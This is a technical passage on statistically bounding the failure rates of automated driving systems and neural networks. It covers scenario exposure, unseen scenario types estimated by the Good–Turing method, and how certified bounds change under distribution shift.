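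In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) use a scenario's exposure (how often it occurs) to set a pass mark. A regulator chooses a tolerable rate for each severity of outcome, and dividing that rate by the exposure gives the share of tests that may end that badly. If the tolerable rate for a severe outcome is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the scenario occurs once an hour, one test in 10 million may end in one. Showing that a vehicle meets this limit would take about 30 million tests without a severe outcome, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of completing 10 million without one.

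Their limit applies to each scenario type separately, so the permitted total depends on how finely someone divides the traffic into types. If someone splits a type that occurs once an hour into ten equally common ones, each occurs a tenth as often, and its permitted failure probability rises to 10⁻⁶. The permitted total then rises from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. Werling and colleagues avoid this by adding up the risk over all hazard scenarios before comparing it with human driving.

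### The uncertainty of a count

Suppose 1,000 hours of recordings contain 12 cases of a lorry losing part of its load. If such cases are independent and their rate is constant, the count has a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 6 to 21 per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were at the lower end, a count of 12 or more would have a probability of 2.5%, as would a count of 12 or fewer if the rate were at the upper end. With 100 cases, the interval would run from 81 to 122.

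If a scenario never occurs in 1,000 hours of recordings, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day could still meet the scenario about 30 times a day.

For common categories, the exposure is usually less uncertain than the crash probability. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulated a simple cruise controller with no human driver to intervene, and estimated 0.15 crashes per hour from scenarios in which a leading vehicle slows down. Uncertainty about the crash probability accounted for 93% of the variance of this estimate, and nearly all of that uncertainty came from the limited data on speeds and decelerations. For cut-ins, the crash probability accounted for 97% of the variance. A category with only 12 recorded occurrences also has only 12 sets of parameters,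 so the density of its parameters is even less certain than its exposure.

### Clusters and overlaps

Real occurrences often cluster, which makes the Poisson interval too narrow. Roadworks, an impatient driver or a wet afternoon can produce many similar scenarios in a short time. The 63 hours of recordings contain 297 cut-ins. If these followed a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the exposure would be 0.27 per hour, but the variation from hour to hour gives 0.52 per hour. The recordings therefore give about as precise an estimate of the exposure as 82 independent cut-ins would.

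Even 0.52 may be too small, because the calculation treats the hours as independent. De Gelder and Op den Camp tested this and found signs of dependence between successive hours for one of the three categories. All 63 hours also came from 20 drivers using the same car on the same route. Celin (2019) appears to use the same drives in the master's thesis *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, and says they took place in the daytime and in dry weather. Correcting the interval would therefore not make these data usable for estimating exposure at night or in rain.

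If the recordings are varied enough, analysts can use larger units. Suppose the 1,000 hours cover ten 100-hour weeks, and nine of the 12 lost loads occurred in one week and the other three in three different weeks. An interval based on the weekly totals then reaches roughly 32 per 1,000 hours instead of 21. Even the 32 is a rough figure, because there are only ten weeks and their totals are so uneven.

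Categories can also overlap. De Gelder and Op den Camp allow a scenario to belong to several categories, and Celin gives the example of a vehicle cutting in while another brakes in front. If both categories include such a scenario, the sum counts its failures twice. This makes Λ too high, which is safe, whereas counting the probability of overlapping certified regions twice is not.

A bigger problem is that the certificates may not cover combinations of scenarios. A proof about cut-ins may hold only if no other vehicle brakes at the same time, and a proof about braking may hold only if nobody cuts in. Suppose each slowdown of a leading vehicle lasts five seconds. At 20.6 per hour, slowdowns take up 2.9% of the time, so 2.9% of cut-ins would begin during one if the two were independent. Adding these to the uncertified cut-ins would nearly double *m*, from 0.03 to about 0.06. The true share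 is probably higher, because dense traffic produces both slowdowns and cut-ins.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The sum also leaves out every category that nobody has listed. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can be claimed to find all hazard scenarios. But an analyst can estimate how often unlisted scenarios occur without knowing what they are.

The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). After *n* independent observations, the estimated probability that the next one belongs to a type never seen before is

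*N*₁/*n*,

where *N*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. To see why, remove each observation in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. It will be missing only if the type occurred once, so *N*₁/*n* is the share of observations that would have been new. Maurer's leave-one-out estimate uses the same reasoning for balls around data points.

Suppose engineers record 10,000 scenarios in 500 hours and sort them into types:

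| Times seen | Number of types | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 to 50 | 9 | 192 |
| More than 50 | 15 | 9,800 |
| Total | 30 | 10,000 |

The estimated probability that a scenario is of an unseen type is 4/10,000 = 0.0004. At 20 scenarios per hour, this means 0.008 such scenarios per hour, or one every 125 hours.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives the expected squared error of the estimate. When the unseen probability is small, the standard error is about √(*N*₁ + 2*N*₂)/*n*, where *N*₂ is the number of types seen twice. Here the standard error is 0.00028, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 0.0009. The approximation is poor for such small counts. For example, it would give a standard error of zero if *N*₁ and *N*₂ were both zero.

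A safer method is to fix the catalogue after the first 5,000 scenarios and count how many of the other 5,000 fit none of its types. If three do, the binomial upper limit on the probability that a new scenario fits none of the types is 0.0016. This limit also holds for the final catalogue, because adding types cannot increase that probability.

Clustered sightings make the Good–Turing estimate too low. Suppose one of the types in the table is a snowplough, which the car met six times on one snowy afternoon and never again. The type doesn't count towards *N*₁, although the recordings include only one day of snow. To correct for this, the analyst can count all occurrences of types seen on only one day and divide by the total hours. With four single sightings and six snowplough sightings, the estimated exposure of unseen types is 10/500 = 0.02 per hour, rather than 0.008.

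### Have engineers recorded enough driving?

Several studies measure whether a collection of recordings is complete, but they define completeness differently. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, ask whether there are enough data to estimate the densities of parameters, which concerns variation within known kinds of driving. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories can reach 100% coverage of the HighD motorway recordings under certain conditions. It leaves the question of whether the recordings themselves are complete to future research. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that the crash probability remains unknown even after tests reach 100% coverage.

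Celin divides the road around the car into 12 zones and defines a scenario type by which zones contain a vehicle, with at most six vehicles. Of the 2,510 possible types, 616 appeared among 23,412 observations, so completeness by this measure is only 25%. The Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of the unseen types is much smaller. It is at most 616/23,412, or 2.6%, the value it would take if each observed type had appeared only once. Most of the missing types have five or six vehicles close to the car, which is rare. But successive observations from the same drive are not independent, so the true probability could be higher than the estimate.

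In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to see every type at least once. They add a hypothetical undiscovered type to the catalogue and simulate draws until every type has appeared. If the undiscovered type has a probability of 0.001 and no known type is much rarer, about 3,000 scenarios are enough in 95% of simulations. They consider the catalogue complete at that level if the collection is larger than this.

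This rules out one missing type of that probability, but not a large number of rarer ones. Suppose there are 500 rare types, each with a probability of 0.0001. After 3,000 scenarios, about 74% of them will still be unseen, with a total probability of 3.7%. The Good–Turing estimate would show this missing probability, because about 111 types would have appeared exactly once, and 111/3,000 is also 3.7%. A sample of 3,000 may also miss at least one type when there are several at the chosen level. With ten types of probability 0.001, the chance of seeing all of them is only about 60%.

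Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same test to categories that a neural network had formed from HighD. The test required 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. The two larger numbers probably reflect known categories with a single example rather than the hypothetical new category. The training data contain 9,841 scenarios, and a category that accounts for one of them needs about 29,500 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing again.

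Roßberg and colleagues point out that a search for predefined tags can't find a kind of scenario that nobody has described. Their network has a similar limitation, because it assigns every scenario to the closest existing category, however poor the match. They also balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so the category frequencies don't match those of real traffic.

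The number of unseen types also depends on how finely engineers define them. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with 1,533 short motion-sensor recordings of two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With still finer definitions, about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The paper presents this as a Good–Turing result, but its calculation uses the observed frequencies, which give every unseen type a probability of zero. Neighbouring recordings also overlap by half, so they are not independent.

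Defining scenario types more coarsely doesn't solve the problem for driving. A catalogue with an "anything else" category has no unseen types, but no verifier can certify that category, so its *m* is 1.

### What unseen categories add to the bound

Nobody can certify a scenario that isn't in the catalogue, so the whole probability of unseen categories belongs to *m*. Let ν₀ be their total exposure and *r*₀ the probability of failure when one occurs. The uncertified mass per scenario is then

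*m* = (Σ ν*ᵢmᵢ* + ν₀) / (Σ ν*ᵢ* + ν₀),

and the failure rate gains a term ν₀*r*₀. Engineers can test known but uncertified scenarios to reduce *r*, but without evidence about unseen ones, *r*₀ is 1.

That difference can make a very small probability account for most of the total. Suppose every known category has the braking controller's failure bound of 0.0004 per occurrence. At 20 scenarios per hour, the known categories contribute 0.008 failures per hour. The unseen categories, at the upper limit of 0.0016 per scenario, contribute about 0.031. If better proofs and more tests cut the known categories' contribution by a factor of ten, the total would fall only from 0.039 to 0.032.

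More recordings reduce ν₀, but perhaps slowly. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the events that expose a system's weaknesses have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of the unknown ones may be too expensive. For example, if the probability of the *k*-th most common type is proportional to 1/*k*², the unseen probability falls roughly as 1/√*n*, so a tenfold reduction takes a hundred times as much driving. If ν₀ is 0.008 per hour after 500 hours, reducing it to 10⁻⁶ per hour would take about 32 billion hours.

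Engineers can also restrict the operational design domain. BMW's system operates only on motorways, in traffic jams and at up to 60 km/h, which rules out many unusual scenarios and makes the remaining ones less severe. For known scenarios that are rare enough, Werling and colleagues assume that the system always behaves hazardously, and accept the resulting risk if it is a small fraction of the total allowed. This test is much harder to pass for unseen scenarios. In an example with invented accident figures, they put the rate of severe and fatal injuries in human driving at 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With 0.031 unseen scenarios per hour, injuries from these scenarios alone would exceed that rate if more than about one in 200,000 of them ended in a severe or fatal injury.

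Justifying a smaller *r*₀ requires evidence from scenarios that were new when the car met them. Suppose engineers freeze the catalogue and the software, then record 30 independent encounters with scenario types not in the catalogue. If the car handles all 30 safely, the 95% upper limit on *r*₀ is about 0.10 for types missing from that catalogue. Once the engineers add these encounters to the catalogue, the limit no longer applies to the types still missing, because they are rarer and may be harder to handle.

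## How far the bound moves when the distribution is wrong

The estimates of *m*, *r* and exposure all come from recordings of past driving. Three kinds of error can make those recordings a poor guide to the inputs that a system will meet:

- **Too few data.** The recordings come from the right traffic but differ from it by chance. More recordings reduce this error, and a confidence bound allows for it. A fitted density adds errors of its own, as the 40-fold gap between the kernel estimate and the flow showed.
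- **The wrong population.** Suppose 3% of cut-ins lie outside the certified region *C* in dry weather and 10% in rain, and a fifth of cut-ins happen in rain. The true *m* is 0.044. If the engineers record only on dry days, more recordings will bring the estimate ever closer to 0.030.
- **A later change.** The recordings matched the traffic when the engineers made them, but then winter came, or drivers learned that automated cars always give way and began to cut in more sharply.

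Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, calls the claim that future conditions will resemble past ones a strong assumption, difficult to justify and even harder to enforce. A confidence level doesn't account for the possibility that this assumption is false. But an analyst can calculate how far the bound would move if the actual distribution differed from the assumed one by a stated amount. Below, λ′, *m*′ and *r*′ are the values under the actual distribution, and P is a probability under the assumed one.

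### Total variation distance

The total variation distance δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A failure of the network is one such event, so

λ′ ≤ λ + δ.

For the braking controller with *r* = 0.01, λ was at most about 0.0004, or one collision in 2,500 cut-ins. A δ of 0.02 raises this limit to about 0.020, or one in 49.

This figure assumes a very specific worst case. An *r* of 0.01 could come from a small group of uncertified cut-ins, 0.03% of all traffic, in which the controller always collides. If another 2% of traffic moves from *C* into that group, *m* rises only from 0.03 to 0.05, but *r* rises from 0.01 to about 0.41. If the same 2% instead spread over all uncertified cut-ins in the old proportions, *r* would stay at 0.01 and the limit would be only 0.0006.

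If new traffic mixes with old so that 98% of cut-ins follow the assumed distribution and 2% are of some other kind, δ is at most 0.02. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the analyst would have to show that at most one cut-in in a million is of an unfamiliar kind.

### Density ratios

If no input becomes more than κ times as likely as the analyst assumed, λ′ is at most κλ. With κ = 2, the controller's limit rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0007. It doesn't double to 0.0008 because the inside error of 10⁻⁴ holds at every certified input and so stays the same.

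A shift can have a large δ and a small κ. If half the traffic disappears and the other half becomes twice as common, δ is 0.5 but κ is only 2, so no failure probability more than doubles. κ can be much larger when the assumed distribution makes a condition rare. If snow accounts for 1% of driving over the year and 20% in January, κ is at least 20 for January. If the assumed distribution had no snow, κ would be infinite.

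The Hellinger distance *H* lies between these two measures and compares the square roots of the densities, with *H*² = 1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*)*p*′(*x*)) d*x*. For small values, √λ′ is at most about √λ + √2 *H*, so an *H* of 0.02 would raise the controller's bound to about 0.0023. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses this distance to bound a network's average loss after a shift. The calculation needs only the mean and variance of the loss under the old distribution, so it works equally well for large networks.

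### Wasserstein distance and margins

None of these measures accounts for how far inputs move. If every gap in traffic shrinks by a millimetre, δ may be close to 0 when the gaps have a smooth density, but it is 1 when the distribution consists of a few exact recorded values. The Wasserstein distance ρ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every gap shrinks by 10 cm, ρ is 0.1 m.

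Choose any distance *t*. If an input ends up outside *C*, either it started within *t* of the uncertified set or it moved at least *t*. Since the average movement is ρ, at most a share ρ/*t* of inputs can have moved that far, and so

*m*′ ≤ P(within *t* of the uncertified set) + ρ/*t*.

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) derives the exact worst case. The certified inputs closest to the edge of *C* move across it first, then those slightly further away, until the average movement over all inputs reaches ρ. If the furthest of these inputs moves a distance *s*, *m*′ is the probability under the original distribution that an input lies within *s* of the uncertified set.

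Suppose that *C* contains every cut-in with a gap above 10 m, that *m* is 0.03, and that each metre of gap just above 10 m contains 1% of cut-ins. With ρ = 0.1 m, the simple formula has its lowest value, 0.093, at *t* = 3.2 m. The exact worst case is 0.075, which results from shortening every gap between 10 and 14.5 m to 10 m and changing nothing else. If all gaps shrank by 10 cm instead, *m*′ would be only 0.031. Because the worst case changes only the gaps just above 10 m, ρ would have to be below 0.05 mm to guarantee that *m* rises by no more than 0.001.

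A margin between the traffic and the edge of *C* limits how much *m* can rise. If no cut-ins had gaps between 10 and 20 m, each cut-in in *C* would have to move at least 10 m to leave it, so the same ρ could raise *m* by at most 0.1/10 = 0.01. Certifying boxes that contain no recorded traffic does not lower *m* under the assumed distribution, but it can create such a margin.

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose a formula that doesn't use regions. It limits the average loss after the shift to the old average loss plus ρ*L*, where *L* is a proven limit on how quickly the loss changes with the input. This requires a smooth loss, whereas *F* jumps between 0 and 1. The proof also has a gap, because it compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same true label. For example, a classifier that always answers "dog" has *L* =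 0, so by this formula its error could never rise, but if the share of dogs falls from 10% to 5%, its error rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) averages a network's performance over random noise added to the input to get a smooth quantity. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a Wasserstein shift of 0.01σ lowers this average by at most about 0.004. This guarantee is useful for a classifier with 90% accuracy, but 0.004 is ten times the braking controller's entire failure bound.

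### Estimating the size of a shift

These formulas help only if the analyst has a limit on δ, κ or ρ. The easiest to get is a lower limit on δ. For any event chosen in advance, the difference between its old and new frequencies can't exceed δ. If the share of cut-ins outside *C* has risen from 3% to 5%, δ is at least 0.02, apart from sampling error.

A safety claim needs an upper limit on δ, but data alone can't provide a useful one when the inputs are continuous. Hore and Barber (2026) prove in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that, for continuous data, any 95% upper limit on δ that makes no assumptions about the distributions must equal 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds even if the two distributions are identical, there is only one parameter and the samples are enormous. Two samples from continuous distributions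 have no points in common, so they can't rule out zero overlap between the distributions.

Dividing the inputs into cells makes it possible to estimate δ, but the estimate can still require many observations. According to results that Hore and Barber cite, estimating δ over *K* cells takes far more than *K*/log *K* observations, and distinguishing a δ of zero from some fixed positive value takes about *K*^(2/3). For the 62,500 cells in the Siemens contest example, these figures are roughly 5,700 and 1,600, ignoring constant factors. The estimate also leaves out any change in the distribution within a cell, so it can be far below the true δ.

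Hore and Barber add the same random noise to both samples and compare the blurred distributions. This gives a valid upper limit without assumptions, but only on the distance between the blurred distributions. Their basic formula adds a margin of 0.032 when each sample has 3,000 points, and reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 3 million points per sample. The amount of noise is hard to choose because too little makes even two samples from the same distribution look completely different, while too much makes all distributions look alike.

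Every comparison gets harder with more dimensions, because a difference can be spread across many small regions that each contain few data points. *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama, 2016) calculates the smallest difference between two densities that any test can reliably detect, measured as a root mean square over the input space. For densities without sudden jumps, this smallest detectable difference shrinks as *n*^(−2/(4+*d*)) with *n* observations and *d* dimensions. Halving it takes 16 times as much data for the four cut-in parameters in the UN regulation, and 1,024 times as much for 16 numbers from an autoencoder.

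Both studies find that the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions in which the data vary, which may be much lower than the number of pixels. An analyst could therefore compress the images before comparing them. But compression can hide a difference and never creates one, so a small δ between compressed images doesn't imply a small δ between the originals.

| Measure | Largest effect | What data can show |
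|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance δ | Adds δ to λ | A lower limit, but no useful upper limit without assumptions |
| Density ratio κ | Multiplies λ by κ | Ratios for a few classes of input, but not for every input |
| Wasserstein distance ρ | Raises *m* to the old probability of lying within *t* of the uncertified set, plus ρ/*t* | An upper limit if there are few parameters and their ranges are bounded |
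| New uncertified mass *m*′ | Replaces *m* | An upper limit from a simple count |

The analyst can avoid this problem by counting how many new unlabelled inputs fall outside *C*, as in the last row. Other differences between the two distributions then don't matter.

### Which terms survive a shift

Certificates remain valid under any shift in the input distribution, such as the shuttle's move from Seville to Bergen. If the failure probability is at most *e*₀ at every input in *C*, its average over *C* is also at most *e*₀, however the shift changes the weights on those inputs.

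An inside error that is only an average, however, can rise when the distribution changes. Suppose a controller always fails in one small box that contains one in 10,000 of the inputs in *C*, and never fails elsewhere in *C*. Its average inside error is 10⁻⁴, the same as the braking controller's. If inputs in that box become 100 times as common, *e* rises to about 0.01. The probability that a certified image has a different true label from the centre of its ball is also an average, as is the probability that hard braking causes a rear-end collision.

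| Term | After the mix of inputs changes |
|---|---|
| *e*, as a limit at every input in *C* | Still valid |
| *e*, as an average over *C* | Needs new labelled tests inside *C* |
| *m* | Needs new unlabelled recordings |
| *r* = 1 | Still valid |
| *r* from tests | Needs new labelled tests outside *C* |

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes probabilistic verification and sampling as brittle under distribution shift, because they rely on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. Both *m* and any *r* below 1 are brittle in this way, but the proof inside *C* still holds when the distribution shifts.

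Suppose an operator moves the braking controller to a city where 5% of cut-ins fall outside *C*. The engineers can estimate this share from unlabelled recordings. Another 299 failure-free tests on the new city's uncertified cut-ins would again support *r* = 0.01, and the bound would be about 0.0006. Showing the same bound by direct testing would take about 5,000 failure-free cut-ins.

Even a limit at every input assumes that the outcome for a given input hasn't changed. The chance of a large radar error, for example, may grow as the radar ages. Worn brakes would invalidate the proof itself, because the car would no longer stop as the verifier's model predicts. For classifiers, a new traffic law can change the correct response to an old sign. Gokavarapu and colleagues have to assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and they point out that you can't tell from unlabelled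 data whether it has.

### Tests spread over demand classes

The outside error *r* is the hardest term to update, because it needs labelled tests. Bishop and Povyakalo show how much old tests are still worth when demands fall into classes and only the frequencies of the classes change. Their bound, max(*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*) × ln(1/α), depends on the largest ratio of a class's frequency to its number of failure-free tests. If the engineers ran *N* tests in proportion to the expected frequencies, every class has the same ratio and the bound is ln(1/α)/*N*. If the actual frequencies differ, the bound grows by the factor

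*S* = max(actual frequency of class *i* / its share of the tests).

Equivalently, only *N*/*S* of the tests still count.

Their example has five classes and 3,000 tests without a failure. The frequency of the rarest class rises by 0.1, and that of the most common class falls by the same amount.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | New frequency | *pᵢ*/*nᵢ* × ln 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.0010 |
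| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.0008 |

Before the change, the 95% bound is 0.001. Afterwards, *S* is 0.102/0.002 = 51, so the formula gives 0.051. The formula is slightly cautious when a class has very few tests. The exact bound is 0.040, because six successes in class 3 can't rule out a failure probability of 0.39, and 0.39 × 0.102 = 0.040. The δ of this shift is 0.1, so adding δ to the old bound would give 0.101. The exact bound is less than half of that because it takes into account which class grew and that the class had some tests.

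If the frequency of any class might rise by Δ*p*, the engineers can add *N*Δ*p* tests (here, 300) to each class before the distribution changes.

| Extra tests | Total | 95% bound if any one class may rise by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.040 |
| 300 in class 3 | 3,300 | 0.0023 |
| 300 in every class | 4,500 | 0.0010 |

Adding tests only to class 3 leaves the bound vulnerable to a shift toward class 1, which has 234 tests and could rise in frequency to 0.178. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps the ratio of frequency to tests at or below 1/3,000, so the original bound holds for any change within the limit.

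Smaller uncertainties require far fewer extra tests. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a system with 50 very rare classes, where 4,600 tests support a bound of 0.001 with 99% confidence. Guaranteeing at least five tests in each rare class takes at most 250 extra tests and protects the bound as long as no rare class has a frequency above about 0.001. If the engineers know nothing about the frequencies, each class in the five-class example needs about 3,000 tests of its own, or 15,000 in total.

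An older formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) × Σ *pᵢ*²/*nᵢ*, is not safe. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the exact bound. They report 0.00207, but that figure leaves out the factor ln(1/α).

### From demand classes to certified cells

Bishop and Povyakalo note that their result also applies when the classes are regions of a program's input space. Certified cells drop out of the maximum, as *C* did earlier, which leaves

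λ′ ≤ *e*₀ + max over uncertified cells of (*pᵢ*′/*nᵢ*) × ln(1/α).

Changes in the frequencies of certified cells don't affect the last term, provided the uncertified cells don't become more common. Suppose the uncertified 3% of cut-ins consists of three cells with probabilities of 0.020, 0.009 and 0.001, and 10,000 failure-free tests follow these proportions. At 95% confidence, the last term is 9 × 10⁻⁶. If the rarest cell becomes ten times as common, the term rises tenfold, because that cell had only 333 tests. Another 3,000 tests in that cell would prevent the increase.

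The result assumes that the mix of inputs within each cell stays the same. If a cell covers all gaps below 10 m, and drivers begin to cut in at 4 m instead of 8 m, the old tests no longer represent the cell, even if its total frequency hasn't changed. Smaller cells reduce this risk but leave fewer tests in each. It therefore makes sense to divide cells along conditions that are likely to change, such as rain or darkness, and keep them large otherwise.

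Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night. For each situation, they record evidence about the perception system's failures separately from evidence about how often the situation occurs. If only the weather changes, engineers can update the frequencies and keep the failure evidence. The method assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation. It also multiplies the probabilities of the individual conditions as if they were independent. If it rains 20% of the time and is windy 10% of the time, this gives 2% for both together, but the true figure would be 10% if it always rained when it was windy.

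How often a system meets each driving condition can affect the estimated failure probability more than the test results do. In an invented example, Popov uses a Bayesian calculation for a fleet that drives 500 miles without an accident. The expected accident probability still rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 per mile, because 127 of those miles were in the most dangerous of five driving conditions, which raised that condition's estimated share of future driving from 10% to 23%. Pooling all the miles would have lowered the estimate. But the rise is justified only if the 500 miles are typical of future use. If test managers deliberately sent the cars into difficult conditions, the mileage is not evidence of how often customers will meet them.

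### Reshaping a test set to match operation

Engineers may not be able to collect new images at all, for reasons of privacy or bandwidth, let alone label them. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023), in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, propose to reuse the old labelled test set by removing images until it resembles what the network meets in operation:

1. The deployed device records how often the values of selected neurons fall in each of a series of bins. It stores these histograms but no images.
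2. An optimisation program removes as few test images as possible, so that each bin's share of the remaining test set is within a tolerance ε of its share in operation.
3. The engineers recalculate the failure rate on the images that remain.

The optimisation is hard because each image affects the histograms of all the selected neurons, so removing an image to improve the match for one neuron can worsen it for another. Cheng and colleagues therefore formulate the task as a mixed integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for each image that the program may remove.

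Cheng and colleagues tried the method on MNIST digits with 20 neurons close to the output and ε = 0.01. The test set contained too many sevens, eights and nines compared with the 5,300 images that represented operational data. With up to 20,000 removable images, the program usually finished in under 15 minutes on a laptop. In most experiments, the proportions of the ten digits moved closer to those in the operational data, although the program never used the operational labels. They call this result preliminary. They compared the proportions of digits but did not compare the estimated failure rate with the actual one.

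The tolerance of 0.01 is large compared with the failure rates that matter for safety. If a condition makes up 0.1% of the test set and 1.1% of operation, the histograms can still match within the tolerance, but failures in that condition have become 11 times as common. Matching each neuron separately also ignores which neurons are active together. If two neurons are each active half the time, their histograms are the same whether they are active at the same time or at different times.

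Removing images from the test set can't show how the network performs in conditions the set lacks, such as snow. The histograms may not reveal that these conditions are missing, because a network that mistakes snow-covered signs for familiar ones can produce familiar values in the neurons near its output.

Removing tests to match the new frequencies also discards evidence. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, the six tests in class 3 would have to make up 10.2% of the test set, so only about 59 of the 3,000 tests could remain. With no failures, those 59 tests support a bound of about 0.05, almost the same as their formula gives. The formula keeps all the tests and shows which class needs more.

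With certified cells, a car could simply count the inputs that fall in *C* and in each uncertified cell, instead of recording neuron values, and send only these counts to the manufacturer. The manufacturer could then calculate *m*′ and every *pᵢ*′ without any images or labels. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would meet about 47,000 cut-ins daily at the rate in de Gelder and Op den Camp's recordings, so a rise in *m* from 0.03 to 0.05 would be obvious within a day. However, cut-ins on the same day share the same weather, so the manufacturer would need counts from many days to distinguish a lasting change from a temporary effect of the weather.

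## Bounds that need less knowledge of the distribution

Counts from a fleet describe past traffic. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on one estimate of future traffic can allow for a set of distributions, or start from a few cautious beliefs about the failure probability. Engineers can also change the system so that its safety depends less on which inputs arrive.

### The worst case over a set of distributions

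An analyst may have an upper limit on the failure probability in each category of input, but only a range for how often each category occurs. To find the worst case, the analyst sets every category to its lowest frequency, then gives the remaining probability to the categories with the highest failure limits first, up to the top of each range. The analyst can also define a set of distributions around a single estimate by limiting their total variation distance from it or their density ratio to it.

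The imprecise Dirichlet model gets the ranges from counts. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a list of frequencies that add up to 1. Used as a prior, meaning a belief held before seeing the data, it has the same effect as adding some imaginary observations to the real ones. An ordinary Bayesian analysis has to specify which categories these imaginary observations belong to. The imprecise model fixes only their total number *s*, usually 1 or 2, and allows every possible division. If *Mₖ* of *M* recorded inputs fall in category *k*, its expected frequency lies between

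*Mₖ*/(*M* + *s*) and (*Mₖ* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*).

As an example, take 1,000 recorded cut-ins for the braking controller, with *s* = 2. Nobody has recorded or tested a cut-in on snow.

| Category | Count | Range of expected frequency | Limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 970 | 0.968 to 0.970 | 0.0001 |
| Uncertified, no snow | 30 | 0.030 to 0.032 | 0.01 |
| Uncertified, snow | 0 | 0 to 0.002 | 1 |

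In the worst case, both imaginary cut-ins occur on snow, and the bound is (970 × 0.0001 + 30 × 0.01 + 2 × 1)/1,002 = 0.0024. If both were certified, the bound would be 0.0004, so allowing for snow makes it six times as large.

The number of categories doesn't affect these ranges. With an ordinary prior of one imaginary observation per category, the expected frequency of snow would be about 0.001, but splitting snow into ten categories would raise it to about 0.01. In the imprecise model, the upper limit for snow stays at 0.002.

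However, the ranges cover only uncertainty about the prior, not sampling variation. The range for uncertified cut-ins without snow ends at 0.032, while the upper 95% confidence limit for 30 cases in 1,000 is about 0.040. The model also assumes that the recordings are a random sample of future traffic.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, use a related model to measure how well a set of test scenarios matches real operation. Their example has 32 categories, one for each combination of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. They fix the prior frequencies and vary only the number of imaginary observations, from 5 to 20. The total variation distance between 1,600 test scenarios and estimated real operation is between 0.001 and 0.005, which they interpret as a close match.

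The example doesn't support that conclusion. The distances are almost proportional to the number of imaginary observations, so they would vanish without a prior. This is what would happen if the "field" counts were the test scenarios' own counts. In that case, the distances also imply that the tests are about 0.37 from the prior frequencies, a poor match. The method could still be useful with independent field data.

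### When the mix of inputs matters

Uncertainty about the mix of categories matters only if their failure probabilities differ. With two categories, moving a share Δ of the inputs from one to the other changes λ by Δ times that difference.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of priors for the failure rates, but its theorems treat the mix of tasks as fixed. A separate experiment in the paper varies the mix of two kinds of reading question. GPT-4o answered 91% of one kind correctly and 55% of the other, so its failure rate would rise from 0.13 to 0.41 if the harder kind grew from 10% to 90% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so its failure rate would rise only from 0.11 to 0.15.

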